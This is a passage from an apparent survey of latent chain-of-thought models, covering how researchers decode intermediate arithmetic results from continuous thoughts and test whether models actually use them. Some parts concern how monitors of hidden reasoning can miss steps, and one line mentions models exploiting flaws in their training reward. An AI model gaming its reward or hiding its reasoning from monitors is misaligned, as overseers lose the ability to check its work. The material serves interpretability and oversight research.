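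Three steps may be few enough for six thoughts to hold every intermediate value. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, varied the length of the chain. They trained much smaller CODI models, usually with three layers and six thoughts, on a task that allows no change in the order of the steps. The model receives numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and updates a running value:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

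"Mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 4, 9 and 6, the intermediate value is 4 × 9 + 1 = 37. The next step gives 37 × 6 + 1 = 223, so the answer is 23.

In these two-step problems, the 37 was readable at all six thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. The model instead got the 6 by attending to it directly from the answer position. Liang and Pan then copied in hidden states from another problem with the same last input but a different intermediate value. If that value is 20, the answer should change from 23 to 21, because 20 × 6 + 1 = 121. The table shows how often the model switched to the other problem's answer, and how accurate it was when the answer position could attend to only one of the thoughts or markers.

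| Position | Switched to the other answer, % | Accuracy with only this position open, % |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 90.1 | 4.9 |
| Thought 1 | 80.1 | 87 |
| Thought 2 | 71.5 | 97 |
| Thought 5 | 0.5 | 47 |
| Thought 6 | 0 | 28 |

The model computes the intermediate result, 37, at the opening marker, but the answer position reads it from the thoughts. Swapping the value at the marker therefore changes everything that follows. Swapping it at the fifth thought has almost no effect because the earlier thoughts still hold the original value. When those earlier thoughts are blocked, the model reaches 47% accuracy using the fifth alone. The fifth thought therefore holds a readable and usable copy of the value, but the model normally has better copies elsewhere.

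Three-step problems, like the team problem, have two intermediate values. In most training runs, both became readable, one early in the thoughts and the other near the closing marker. In some runs, only the later value became readable.

On problems with four or more steps, even those with 31, the models usually showed only the last intermediate value or sometimes the last two. Neither varying the number of thoughts from 1 to 20 nor using up to seven layers reliably yielded a longer chain of intermediate values.

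Many of the missing values, which look like skipped steps, are unnecessary because different values can give the same result at the next step. Modulo 50, for example, multiplying by 6 and adding 1 turns both 37 and 12 into 23, so the later steps are the same for both. A multiplier that shares a factor *d* with the modulus merges the possible values in groups of *d*. With modulus 50, 29 of the 49 nonzero multipliers do this. A model can therefore do fairly well with a rough summary of the early steps and the exact values of the last few.

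With a prime modulus, no multiplier turns two different values into the same value, so every early difference persists to the end. Liang and Pan compared moduli on sequences of up to 32 numbers. The last column below follows from their formula.

| Modulus | Written reasoning, % | CODI, % | No reasoning, % | Multipliers that merge values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 0 of 40 |
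| 48 | 100 | 91.1 | 45.6 | 31 of 47 |
| 49 | 100 | 20.0 | 8.5 | 6 of 48 |
| 50 | 100 | 44.0 | 25.8 | 29 of 49 |

At modulus 41, even the last intermediate value disappeared from the thoughts. CODI also does badly at modulus 49, which is not prime but has few multipliers that merge values. This supports Liang and Pan's explanation that CODI handles long chains when it doesn't need to retain the early steps.

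They found the same pattern in a task without modular arithmetic, where a model applies a sequence of functions from a fixed set of eight to one of 50 states. With five steps, the thoughts showed the whole chain of intermediate values when all eight functions merged states, only the late values when some did, and no clear chain when none did. The number of steps at which step-by-step reasoning ends therefore depends on how much information the task lets the model discard, as well as on the model and its training.

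### How far the findings generalise

There is better evidence that CODI models hold intermediate results than for where they hold them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found such results across a wider range of arithmetic problems, but the finding about the third and fifth positions comes from one trained model on templates that always have two intermediate values. If each value takes two thoughts, six thoughts can hold only about three values, while some problems in GSM8k-Aug have eight steps.

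The positions differ in other CODI models. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives an example with the steps 500 + 800 = 1300, 1300 × 0.1 = 130 and 1300 + 130 = 1430. The even-numbered thoughts repeatedly favour 130, while the third and fifth favour punctuation and the word "on". The model answers 1330 instead of 1430, so this may be a failed calculation rather than a different layout, but a monitor that looked only at positions three and five would miss the 130.

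Retraining can also change the mechanism. *SCIT* (2026) examines which of the keys and values that attention stores at each position carry the answer. GPT-2 CODI models trained from other random seeds performed competently but did not reproduce the original model's mechanism. The alternation may not be specific to CODI, since Aswal and colleagues found a similar pattern in control models.

Cywinski and colleagues caution that CODI's training on written reasoning may also make its thoughts easier to read. Liang and Pan's experiments with the training losses support this concern. The late intermediate values remained readable when they removed only the loss that aligns student and teacher, but no longer appeared reliably when they also removed the teacher's training on written steps.

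## Recovering a whole chain of reasoning steps

A single readable number, such as the 8 in the team problem, accounts for one step of a solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote two search programs to measure how often the thoughts contain every step, in an order that leads to the answer. The first, backtracking, looks for a solution the researcher already has, while the second, forward chaining, generates its own. They ran both on Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B.

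Both programs work on the token lists from vocabulary projection. Neither is trained, so neither can learn the reasoning steps itself, as the linear map of Chang and colleagues could. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched only arithmetic problems, because the same models almost always give the same answers on ProsQA and PrOntoQA without any thoughts.

### Backtracking from the answer

In one test problem, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, and 4 yogurts cost $5. The question is how much he spends in 30 days. The gold trace is 2 × 30 = 60, 60 ÷ 4 = 15 and 5 × 15 = 75.

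Backtracking first turns this trace into a tree. The answer, 75, is at the root, and the two numbers that produce it, 5 and 15, are its branches. The 15 branches into 60 and 4, and the 60 into 2 and 30. The program then takes the ten highest-scoring tokens at each position and searches from the end:

1. It checks that 75 is in the list at the answer position.
2. It looks for 5 and 15 in the lists at earlier positions.
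3. From the position where it found 15, it looks further back for 60 and 4, and then from the 60 for 2 and 30.

The trace counts as found only if every number turns up, each at an earlier position than the result it helps to produce.

For this problem, the GPT-2 CODI model has 60 at the top of the list for its first thought and 15 at the top for its third. None of the lists contain 2, 30, 4 or 5. The search therefore fails if every number has to come from a thought, but succeeds if numbers in the question also count. Counting them is reasonable, because the model can attend to the question at any point and doesn't have to copy a 4 into a thought. But it also makes the search much easier, since only 60 and 15 are left to find in this problem.

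Most word problems have more than one correct solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe added valid alternatives from an existing collection, for a median of five traces per problem. As a control, they took five traces of the same length from unrelated problems and checked whether the program could find any of them. The table shows the results for the GPT-2 models on 1,194 test problems.

| Share of problems with a trace, % | Coconut, right answers | Coconut, wrong answers | CODI, right answers | CODI, wrong answers |
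|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gold trace, thoughts only | 54 | 19 | 5 | 2 |
| Any valid trace, thoughts only | 65 | 24 | 8 | 4 |
| Original gold trace, question numbers allowed | 85 | 29 | 61 | 19 |
| Any valid trace, question numbers allowed | 93 | 36 | 71 | 24 |
| Any of five unrelated traces, question numbers allowed | 7 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Three of the four models, all except Coconut on GPT-2, contain a valid trace in 65% to 71% of correct answers when numbers from the question count toward the trace, but in only 8% to 17% when they don't. Their thoughts mostly show intermediate results and leave out the numbers used to compute them.

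### Longer solutions

The rate also depends on the length of the solution. This table covers correct answers only and allows question numbers.

| Steps in the solution | Coconut, % (problems) | CODI, % (problems) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 (10) | 69 (13) |
| 2 | 99 (187) | 85 (222) |
| 3 | 95 (143) | 73 (172) |
| 4 | 79 (47) | 50 (88) |
| 5 | 38 (13) | 20 (20) |

A two-step solution has only one intermediate result, so Coconut's 99% means that this number was almost always somewhere in the lists. One-step solutions have no intermediate result. The searches that fail on these presumably involve a number that the question doesn't state, such as the seven days in a week.

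Some decline is inevitable because a single missing number makes the search fail. Suppose CODI showed each intermediate result independently with an 85% chance, the rate seen in two-step problems. The program would then find a complete trace in 72% of three-step, 61% of four-step and 52% of five-step problems. The observed rate matches this almost exactly for three-step problems but is well below it for four-step and five-step problems, so the thoughts seem to show a smaller share of the intermediate results in longer solutions. This fits Liang and Pan's finding that early values disappear in long chains, although the five-step figures come from only 13 and 20 problems.

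A search can also fail because the model used different steps. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The gold trace adds Monic's 36 to Bo's 40 to get 76, then adds Rani's 46 to reach 122. Coconut's thoughts show 36, 46 and 40 but no 76, and its answer of 122 is correct. It probably added the three numbers in one step. The alternative traces didn't cover this possibility because they always had as many steps as the original. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their rates as a lower bound on how much of the reasoning is readable.

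### Forward chaining from the thoughts

Forward chaining proposes a formula for each decoded number and tests the formula by editing the question. It works without a gold trace, so in principle it can also explain a wrong answer.

In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, and the task is to find how many were given out. The Llama CODI model correctly answers 390. The highest-scoring whole number in its third thought is 17, which the program takes to be the result of a step. The program then tries the four arithmetic operations on two or three numbers at a time, taken from the question, earlier results or the list of an earlier thought.

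The correct formula, 22 − 5, gives 17, but so does 5 + 22 − 10, which makes no sense in the story. To choose between them, the program tests each formula three times. In each test, it changes one number in the question, runs the model again and compares the new top number in the third thought with the formula's prediction.

| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Third thought shows |
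|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 16 | not tested | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | not tested | 7 | 17 |

The correct formula passes all three of its tests and the other passes one. The program finds 22 + 17 = 39 at the fifth thought and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer in the same way. It then works backwards from the step that produces the answer, keeping only the steps that feed into it. The trace counts as verified if every step in it passes the required number of tests. Here the last step passed two out of three, so the trace is verified if the requirement is one or two passes but not three.

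Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran forward chaining on the 460 problems where they could identify every number exactly. When Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, they found and verified a trace in 93% of cases if each step had to pass one test, 84% if it had to pass two, and 67% if it had to pass all three.

The 93% is too generous, since the nonsensical 5 + 22 − 10 also passes one test. Any formula that adds the 22 once will predict the change from 17 to 18. Requiring three passes excludes most such coincidences, but it also rejects steps that the program decoded correctly. For example, when the 5 became a 6, the third thought changed to 16 as it should, but the top number in the fifth thought was 40, not the correct 38. The model had made a mistake in 22 + 16, so a test of that addition would fail even though addition was the right reading. (The model's answer to the edited question was 400, which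 is what 40 × 10 gives.)

Moving from GPT-2 to Llama changed the rates by no more than 8 points for CODI but lowered them by up to 49 points for Coconut. The Llama version of Coconut also loses little accuracy when researchers overwrite its thoughts with averages, so it may do much of its calculation elsewhere.

### Did the model follow the trace?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude from the backtracking results that the models probably solve these problems by calculating intermediate results and combining them, as a model that writes out its reasoning would. They call this evidence correlational, and they make no causal claim for forward chaining either.

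The comparison with unrelated traces rules out chance matches as the main explanation. If the lists were long enough to contain almost any small calculation, the program would find unrelated traces about as often as gold ones. It finds unrelated traces in only 2% to 8% of problems, compared with 65% to 93% for gold traces.

However, unrelated traces are easy to reject because they use another problem's numbers and usually end in a different answer. If the program drops a trace when its final number is missing from the answer position, as it does with gold traces, it rejects most unrelated traces before searching the thoughts. A harder control would use the problem's own numbers in a wrong calculation that happens to give the right answer. The medals problem shows that such calculations exist for single steps, because 5 + 22 − 10 fits the unedited lists as well as 22 − 5 does.

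Editing the questions resolves this objection, at least when the test is strict. The edits show that the third thought's number depends on the 22 and the 5 but not on the 10, which searching a fixed list could not establish.

Models can also fail this kind of test. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) edited 405 ProsQA problems so that the correct answer switched to the other of the two categories. Of the problems each model had originally answered correctly, GPT-2 with written reasoning changed to the new answer on 72.5%, Coconut on 16.6% and CODI on 3.8%. Accuracy was 96.8% after edits that left the correct answer unchanged, so the editing did not cause general confusion. These results are not directly comparable with the arithmetic ones, because they concern answers rather than decoded thoughts. They do suggest that the way arithmetic thoughts follow the question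 is a real finding and may not extend to other tasks.

The edits cannot show that the answer depends on the thought. When the 22 becomes 23, the third thought changes to 18 and the answer to 410. The model may have used the 18 to calculate the 410, but it could also have ignored the thought and calculated the answer directly from the 23, the 5 and the 10 in the question. To tell which, one has to keep the question fixed and change the thought, as Cywinski and colleagues did with moderate success for the fifth thought.

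There is also a case in which the decoded steps and the answer clearly part ways. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, train a model to produce thoughts and then to translate those thoughts into written steps without seeing the question again. In one problem, Tom sails from 1 to 4 PM at 10 miles per hour and returns at 6, and the question is how long the return takes. The Llama-3.2-1B version translated its thoughts as 4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30 and 30 ÷ 6 = 5, which is correct, but it answered 2. The thoughts must have carried enough for the translation, since the question was no longer there to consult. The model evidently didn't use that information in the same way when it answered. (It may also have done some of the arithmetic only while translating.)

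A readable trace also doesn't show that feeding thoughts back into the model produced the trace. Aswal and colleagues trained a control on Coconut's schedule but replaced the thoughts with fixed learned tokens. They found correct intermediate results more often in this control than in CODI.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue that a plausible trace is useful even without causal proof. Written reasoning doesn't always match a model's actual computation either, yet it has helped researchers catch models that exploit flaws in their training reward. But written reasoning can reveal a plan that nobody thought to look for, while forward chaining can only return formulas built from four operations. Forward chaining also requires each step to depend on something in the question that the researcher can edit. It cannot handle tasks where most steps end in "true" or "false", because many steps would have the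 same result and couldn't be told apart.

### Why wrong answers are harder to explain

Both programs perform worst when the model's answer is wrong, which is when a person checking its reasoning most needs to see it. Across the four models, backtracking finds a gold trace for 24% to 36% of wrong answers. Forward chaining verifies a trace less often for wrong answers than for correct ones, by up to 62 percentage points for Coconut on GPT-2.

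The low backtracking rate is partly a result of the method, because the program searches for a correct solution that the model may never have attempted. The search can't start unless the correct answer is among the top ten tokens at the answer position, which is true for only 46.5% to 56.0% of wrong answers.

When backtracking does succeed on a wrong answer, the trace can be misleading because it leads to the correct answer, not the one the model gave. One problem asks how much money Bailey started with if she receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. The gold trace is 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. All these numbers are in Coconut's lists, with 60 in sixth place at the answer position, so the program reports the trace as found. But the model answers 140, which is also the top token in its fifth thought. It apparently added the 40 instead of subtracting it.

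Forward chaining has no such bias towards the correct solution, so its lower rate on wrong answers needs another explanation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model often skips steps when it fails, or at least doesn't show them, and that skipping steps makes a miscalculation more likely. Wrong answers are probably also more common on long problems, whose steps are harder to decode even when the answer is correct.

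Forward chaining also cannot recognise a step that the model miscalculated, because it considers only formulas that give exactly the decoded number. In the edited medals problem, the thought that should have shown 38 showed 40. Forward chaining would never propose 22 + 16 for that thought, because the sum is not 40. It would either find no formula or choose an irrelevant one that happens to give 40. The program can still detect a mistake in planning, such as adding Bailey's 40.

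Results for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are similar. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate from 0 to 1 how well a 3-billion-parameter model's translated thoughts agreed with its answers. The average was about 0.5 for correct answers and 0.26 for wrong ones. They take the gap as evidence that the translations reflect real reasoning. The low score for wrong answers also means that the translated thoughts usually don't account for those answers.

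Decoding could still help flag errors, because answers without a verified trace are more likely to be wrong. If forward chaining verified a trace for 93% of correct answers and 31% of wrong ones (the 62-point gap applied to the most lenient test), and a third of all answers were correct (roughly Coconut's accuracy with GPT-2), about 95% of the answers without a verified trace would be wrong. But about 40% of the answers with a verified trace would also be wrong, so a person who trusted all of them would often be mistaken.

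## How decoding depends on the tie between thoughts and language

Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, so their thoughts may decode to intermediate results mainly because training taught them to replace written steps. If so, hidden reasoning should be harder to read in models that never had to replace such steps, and easier to read in models that learn to turn each thought into text. Liang and Pan's experiments give some support to this explanation, since intermediate values stopped appearing reliably once they removed CODI's training on written steps.

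### Models that repeat their layers

Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, does its extra computation within a single position and produces no continuous thoughts. Two opening layers process the text, four middle layers run repeatedly, and two closing layers, called the coda, prepare the choice of the next token. Huginn learned to work this way in pretraining, by predicting ordinary text, and its training did not pair passes through the middle layers with reasoning steps.

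In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate results in Huginn using questions such as 2 × 3 + 1. They told the model to give only the answer and ran the middle layers 16 times. Huginn answered 19% of 2,000 questions correctly. For the main analysis, they kept 67 correct answers where the intermediate result (here 6) and the final result (7) were different single digits.

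Both the 6 and the 7 climbed the list of likely tokens quickly in Huginn's first few passes, with the final result, the 7, generally ahead. If Huginn worked step by step, the 6 should have climbed first and the 7 some passes later. The two did swap places at around the sixth pass in most examples, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may have been re-evaluating its answer. But their only comparison token was "the", which is a weak control because any digit may climb when a model is about to write a digit. Comparing the 6 with an unrelated digit would have shown whether it climbed only because it was a digit.

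The tokens the researchers could read also depended on the layer and the lens. They used the ordinary logit lens and a "coda lens", which passes the hidden state through the final two layers before projecting it. The table shows some of the top tokens from two of the middle layers.

| Middle layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 1, "answer" | "answer", "clarification", "spa" |
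| Fourth | "inc", "unity", "friendships" | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

Someone who used only the logit lens on the fourth layer would conclude that it holds nothing about arithmetic. Lu and colleagues suggest that this layer's format may differ because the layer feeds both the coda and the next pass. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many looped models each repeated layer settles into its own fixed point, so the hidden state follows the same cycle on every pass. This would explain why the mismatch between layers persists.

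Huginn is a poor test of the hypothesis, though, because it may have had little hidden reasoning to find. On GSM8K, it scored at most 4.9% without written reasoning, even with 256 passes, compared with 24.9% with written reasoning, or 38.1% under more lenient marking. Lu and colleagues do not rule out a hidden chain of reasoning that their tools could not detect.

### Readable where training reads

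Ouro, another model that learned to loop in pretraining, allows a comparison within a single network. Its 2.6-billion-parameter version runs all 48 layers four times, and training scores the next-token prediction at the end of every loop. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) projected its hidden states through the output matrix. At the ends of the first three loops, the top token matched the model's final choice in up to 92% of cases. One layer before the final output, it matched in only 71%, although the computation was almost finished. The difference is that training had applied the output matrix to the loop ends and not to that layer.

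Wang and Reid also tracked the concept "Italy" as the model processed the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is...", which never names the country. They fitted linear maps that estimate how a state in one layer affects a later one. Within a loop, such a map preserved "Italy" through to the loop's end. A map from the middle of the second loop to the middle of the third lost it, even though both states represented Italy. They attribute this to each loop converting its results into a form close to tokens, which the next loop encodes again.

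When researchers inserted new concepts into the models' hidden states, Ouro could name them, but Huginn, whose training scores only the final output, failed in all 97 attempts. Yet 98% of the time, Huginn put into words content that it had computed itself, so its hidden states can still be expressed in language despite the lack of training at each pass.

This supports a modified version of the hypothesis, in which a state is readable as whatever training required it to predict. For Ouro that is the next word, which need not be an intermediate result. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) decoded the states of eight looped models after every pass. In six of them, 76% to 89% of answer tokens were already final after the first pass. In Huginn, only a third were final after the first pass, and the share didn't reach 90% until the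 eighth to eleventh of 16 passes. Many tokens in an answer are easy to predict, so we can learn little from these averages about the ones that need calculation. Still, later passes in most of these models mainly increase the model's confidence in a word it has already chosen.

### Thoughts that drift from the vocabulary

Thoughts trained on written steps can also lose their connection to words. Wei and colleagues gave a GPT-2 Coconut model five latent steps instead of the usual three, with two thoughts per step. Some training runs collapsed, and accuracy fell to 12.5%. The table compares the average distance between thoughts with their average distance from the centre of the word embeddings.

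| Coconut model | Between thoughts | From the vocabulary's centre |
|---|---|---|
| One latent step | 20.3 | 36.2 |
| Five steps, successful | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Five steps, collapsed | 4.2 | 39.4 |
| With SIM-CoT | 32.8 | 29.8 |

In the collapsed model, the thoughts were nearly identical and lay further from the average token embedding. Wei and colleagues treat both changes as signs of failure, but the similarity is the clearer sign, because the thoughts of a working model with a single latent step lie almost as far from that average. Distance from the average is also only a rough guide to readability, since a distant thought can still point towards a particular token.

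The collapsed thoughts still decoded, mostly to numbers, but the operators had almost disappeared. Wei and colleagues take the missing operators as evidence of lost reasoning. However, Dilgren and Wiegreffe rarely saw operators even in working models, so the absence of operators alone is not a reliable sign of collapse.

### Training a decoder with the thoughts

SIM-CoT prevents this collapse through its second model, the decoder, which has to write each step from its thought alone. If $y_{k,j}$ is the *j*th token of step *k*, the added loss is

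$$L_{\text{step}} = -\sum_k \sum_j \log p(y_{k,j} \mid z_k,\, y_{k,1}, \dots, y_{k,j-1})$$

The error passes back through the decoder into the thought. If a thought leaves out the 180 promotions, the decoder has a harder time writing "600 × 30/100 = 180", and the resulting error corrects the thought. Adding SIM-CoT to CODI also raised accuracy on GSM8K, from 52.7% to 56.1% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 61.1% to 64.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Researchers can keep the decoder after training and use it to read the thoughts.

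Pairing the 1-billion-parameter model with larger decoders, of 3 and 8 billion parameters, lowered accuracy to about 50%, below the result without SIM-CoT. Wei and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the two models' internal representations. Another possibility is that a stronger decoder can predict more of the step from a poor thought, so training does less to improve the thought.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes PLaT, which keeps its decoder permanently. A "planner" produces a series of vectors from the question, and the decoder can turn each vector into up to eight tokens of text. The planner never receives this text, so its vectors are the same whether or not the decoder writes out the intermediate steps. The decoder also writes the final answer, which ends the process.

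Wang and colleagues sampled ten texts from each vector and got an average of 4.6 different fragments, of which 4.3 were compatible with the reference solution. One vector can thus have several acceptable readings, and nothing marks one of them as the step the planner took. On the first attempt, PLaT solved 36.2% of GSM8K problems on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 54.6% for CODI. With 128 attempts, at least one was correct for 80.6% of problems, compared with 72.4% for CODI.

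FLaRe, a flow-matching method by Ouali and colleagues, trains its decoder before there are any thoughts to decode. An encoder compresses a written chain of equations into eight vectors, and the decoder learns to restore the equations from the vectors alone. The researchers then freeze the decoder. A separate model learns to turn random noise into such vectors for a given question. It also learns to write an answer from the question and the vectors, without using the decoder.

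### How much the decoders recover

Ouali and colleagues tested whether the text decoded from a thought contained every intermediate result of the reference solution in the right order. All the models were fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-1B. FLaRe passed on 46.0% of GSM8K questions, and on 48.6% after further training on its own successful solutions. When each thought was decoded as the top token of its vocabulary projection, CODI passed on 38.5% and Coconut on 19.1%. PCCoT, which refines all its thoughts together, passed on 7.8%. A control with six pause tokens and no thoughts passed on 3.8%, and random numbers matched in at most 0.3% of cases.

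The comparison is not quite even, because FLaRe had to produce complete values, including the final one, while the other models needed to match only the first token of a number. But the other models were limited to one decoded token per thought, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered more from Coconut and CODI with longer lists. FLaRe's failures also include wrong solutions and correct solutions that used different steps from the reference. Its decoded text reached the right answer on 62.6% of questions, so when it was right, it usually showed the reference steps too.

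A decoder trained to read CODI's thoughts gains about ten points over plain projection. The gain is smaller than one might expect, which suggests that CODI's training on written steps already makes much of the thoughts' content readable.

### A plausible step the model did not use

The main objection to all these decoders is that they learn to write sensible steps, which may not be the steps the model used. Wang and colleagues concede that PLaT's fluent text can "fail to faithfully describe the computation that produced an answer". This happened in the boat trip example in the previous section, where the translated thoughts gave 5 but the model answered 2.

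Hiding the question from the decoder answers part of the objection. SIM-CoT, PLaT and FLaRe's equation decoder all do this, so problem-specific numbers in the text must come from the thought. FLaRe can also write its steps as prose, but the decoder is then given the question, so the prose is weaker evidence. Even without the question, a decoder can correct the thought or carry out calculations that the model did not. FLaRe's decoder has 3 billion parameters, three times as many as the model it decodes, and was trained on deliberately corrupted vectors. Its text reached the right answer on 62.6% of questions, compared with 59.1% for the model's own answers. Ouali and colleagues attribute such gaps to the decoder's ability to turn an imprecise thought into a well-formed solution.

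The frozen decoder cannot adapt to the thoughts it later decodes. But it still influences them, because the further training stage keeps only thoughts whose decoded text ends in the correct answer.

### The twin-question test

Ouali and colleagues address the objection more directly by giving a model the thought from a slightly different question. In one example, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question is how old he will be in 3 years. The steps are 9 × 2 = 18 and 18 + 3 = 21. In the altered question, Ann is 8, so the steps are 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 3 = 19. The researchers save the model's thought from the altered question and insert it when the model answers the original. An answer of 19 matches the inserted thought, 21 matches the original question, and any other number matches neither.

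The test used 824 pairs. The last column of the table covers only pairs where the model answered both questions correctly without a swap, so the inserted thought should have been good enough for the model to follow.

| Model | Follows the thought, % | Keeps the original answer, % | Follows, where both were correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.2 | 0.2 | 99.9 |
| FLaRe, first stage | 39.7 | 8.7 | 91.4 |
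| FLaRe, after further training | 37.3 | 15.0 | 76.1 |
| CODI | 31.8 | 19.8 | 68.4 |
| PCCoT | 27.7 | 20.8 | 62.3 |
| Coconut | 7.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

FLaRe's overall rates look low mainly because it often fails on the twin question. In at least 96% of the pairs where its answer matched neither question, it got the twin wrong even without a swap. The further training raised accuracy but made the model follow its thoughts less often.

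Ouali and colleagues also decoded the inserted thoughts, because a model could follow a thought even if the decoded text described it incorrectly. They used the pairs in which the edit changed an intermediate value, such as from 18 to 16.

| Model | Decoded text shows the twin's values, % | Answer is the twin's, % | Both, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 24.8 | 40.3 | 16.1 |
| Coconut | 44.7 | 8.9 | 6.4 |
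| FLaRe, after further training | 81.5 | 44.1 | 41.8 |

Coconut's thoughts showed the twin's values five times as often as its answers followed them, as expected if the objection is right. With CODI, by contrast, projection did not show the twin's values in most cases where the answer followed the twin. With FLaRe, the text showed the twin's values in about 95% of such cases.

The reverse figure matters more to someone reading the text. When FLaRe's text showed the twin's values, the answer was the twin's only about half the time. Ouali and colleagues explain that in the other cases the thought usually went wrong after the intermediate value, so the answer matched neither question. The text might still faithfully report a wrong calculation. Checking whether the answer equals the last number in the decoded text, even when that number is wrong, would help settle this.

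The test also replaces the whole thought at once. FLaRe's vectors encode a complete solution, including the final 19, so the model could copy the 19 and ignore the intermediate 16. For a sharper test, researchers could use FLaRe's encoder to encode a chain with a different intermediate value but the same final one, and see whether the answer follows the intermediate value or the final one.

### Saying some of the steps aloud

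*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents VITAL, which avoids the need for a decoder by having the model write a few words of its reasoning. A small added network determines at each position whether the model should write a token or feed its hidden state back. For training, a separate model scores the tokens of each written step by importance. The top 20% stay as words, and each stretch between them becomes one continuous thought. Numbers make up a much larger share of what VITAL writes than of ordinary written reasoning.

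Unlike PLaT's text, these words become inputs to the rest of the reasoning. On Llama-3.2-1B, VITAL solved 46.0% of GSM8K problems with an average of 11.4 tokens and thoughts, compared with 49.4% and 28.3 tokens for full written reasoning. The choice of words affected accuracy somewhat. Across four arithmetic tests, the larger Qwen3-1.7B averaged 65.4% with the most important tokens, 64.1% with random ones and 62.1% with the least important.

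A written 16 is available to the later steps, but the model may not use it, and the calculation between two written numbers stays hidden. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL may reveal only a few of these words rather than the full reasoning.

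## What it means for one thought to hold several candidate steps

The readings described so far are mostly attempts to find one result in each thought, such as the 8 in the team problem. For ProsQA, Hao and colleagues made two bolder claims, that a thought can be superposed, meaning it holds several possible next steps, and that a chain of thoughts can follow all of them in parallel, as in a breadth-first search. These claims need separate evidence because a model could hold several steps without following any of them.

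### Superposition of candidate steps

In the ProsQA problem about Tom, he is both a terpus and a dumpus, and only "terpus" leads to the answer. Suppose the model has a direction $u_v$ for each category *v*. A thought that superposes Tom's two categories then has the form

$$z = \alpha_1 u_{\text{terpus}} + \alpha_2 u_{\text{dumpus}} + r$$

where both weights are well above zero and *r* is whatever else the thought contains. The directions need not be token embeddings, so vocabulary projection may fail to show them.

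For a thought to hold two candidate steps, the next pass must also be able to use both. Otherwise, the definition is too broad. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) defines reasoning in superposition as having a hidden state that encodes a distribution over several continuations in token space. Taken literally, this is true of the last hidden state in any language model, because the output matrix turns every such state into a distribution.

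Much of that spread is unrelated to competing steps. A model may split probability between "so" and "therefore", which lead to the same calculation. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked at uncertain predictions in ordinary language models, the alternatives were mostly prepositions or punctuation. Even a spread over real alternatives can simply reflect uncertainty about which is correct. If a model has narrowed the next step in the solution to "terpus" or "dumpus" but has no basis for choosing between them, giving each 50% minimizes its training loss, though it has not yet followed either one.

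Interpretability researchers also use "superposition" in an older sense. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), it means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. One network in the paper stores five features in two dimensions by giving them directions that form a pentagon. This works because few features are active at a time. The candidate steps in a thought are active together, which makes such packing harder. If the five directions stood for five categories, a thought that held the first and third in equal amounts would point in the same direction as the second. ProsQA doesn't require any packing, since GPT-2's hidden states have far more dimensions than a problem has nodes.

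Other methods put several candidates into the vector from outside. Soft Thinking, which needs no training, replaces the chosen token with an average of token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the model has just computed:

$$\tilde{e}_t = \sum_k p_{t,k}\, e_k$$

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues distinguish forced superposition, in which a thought is constructed as a mixture of words, from learned superposition, which emerges when a model trains on a task that rewards parallel exploration. Finding several words in a forced mixture reveals nothing about the model, which may not even use them. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found that a 32-billion-parameter model mostly followed the most probable word. *MUX* (2026) falls between the two kinds because it trains each thought to match a weighted mixture of the words in the written reasoning it replaces,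 whereas Coconut's training prescribes no mixture.

### From several candidates to a search

Breadth-first search explores a graph outward from a starting node, one arrow at a time, along every branch. The frontier is the set of nodes it has just reached. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, define it as

$$F_0 = \{r\}, \qquad F_{d+1} = \{v : \text{an arrow leads from some } u \in F_d \text{ to } v\}$$

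where *r* is the starting node. The table applies this to Tom's problem.

| Arrows from Tom | Frontier | Nodes reached so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tom | 1 |
| 1 | terpus, dumpus | 3 |
| 2 | fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus | 7 |
| 3 | brimpus, lorpus, yerpus, lempus | 9 |
| 4 | lempus | 9 |

Brimpus appears twice because Tom can reach it directly from terpus or through gerpus. A textbook search would skip it the second time.

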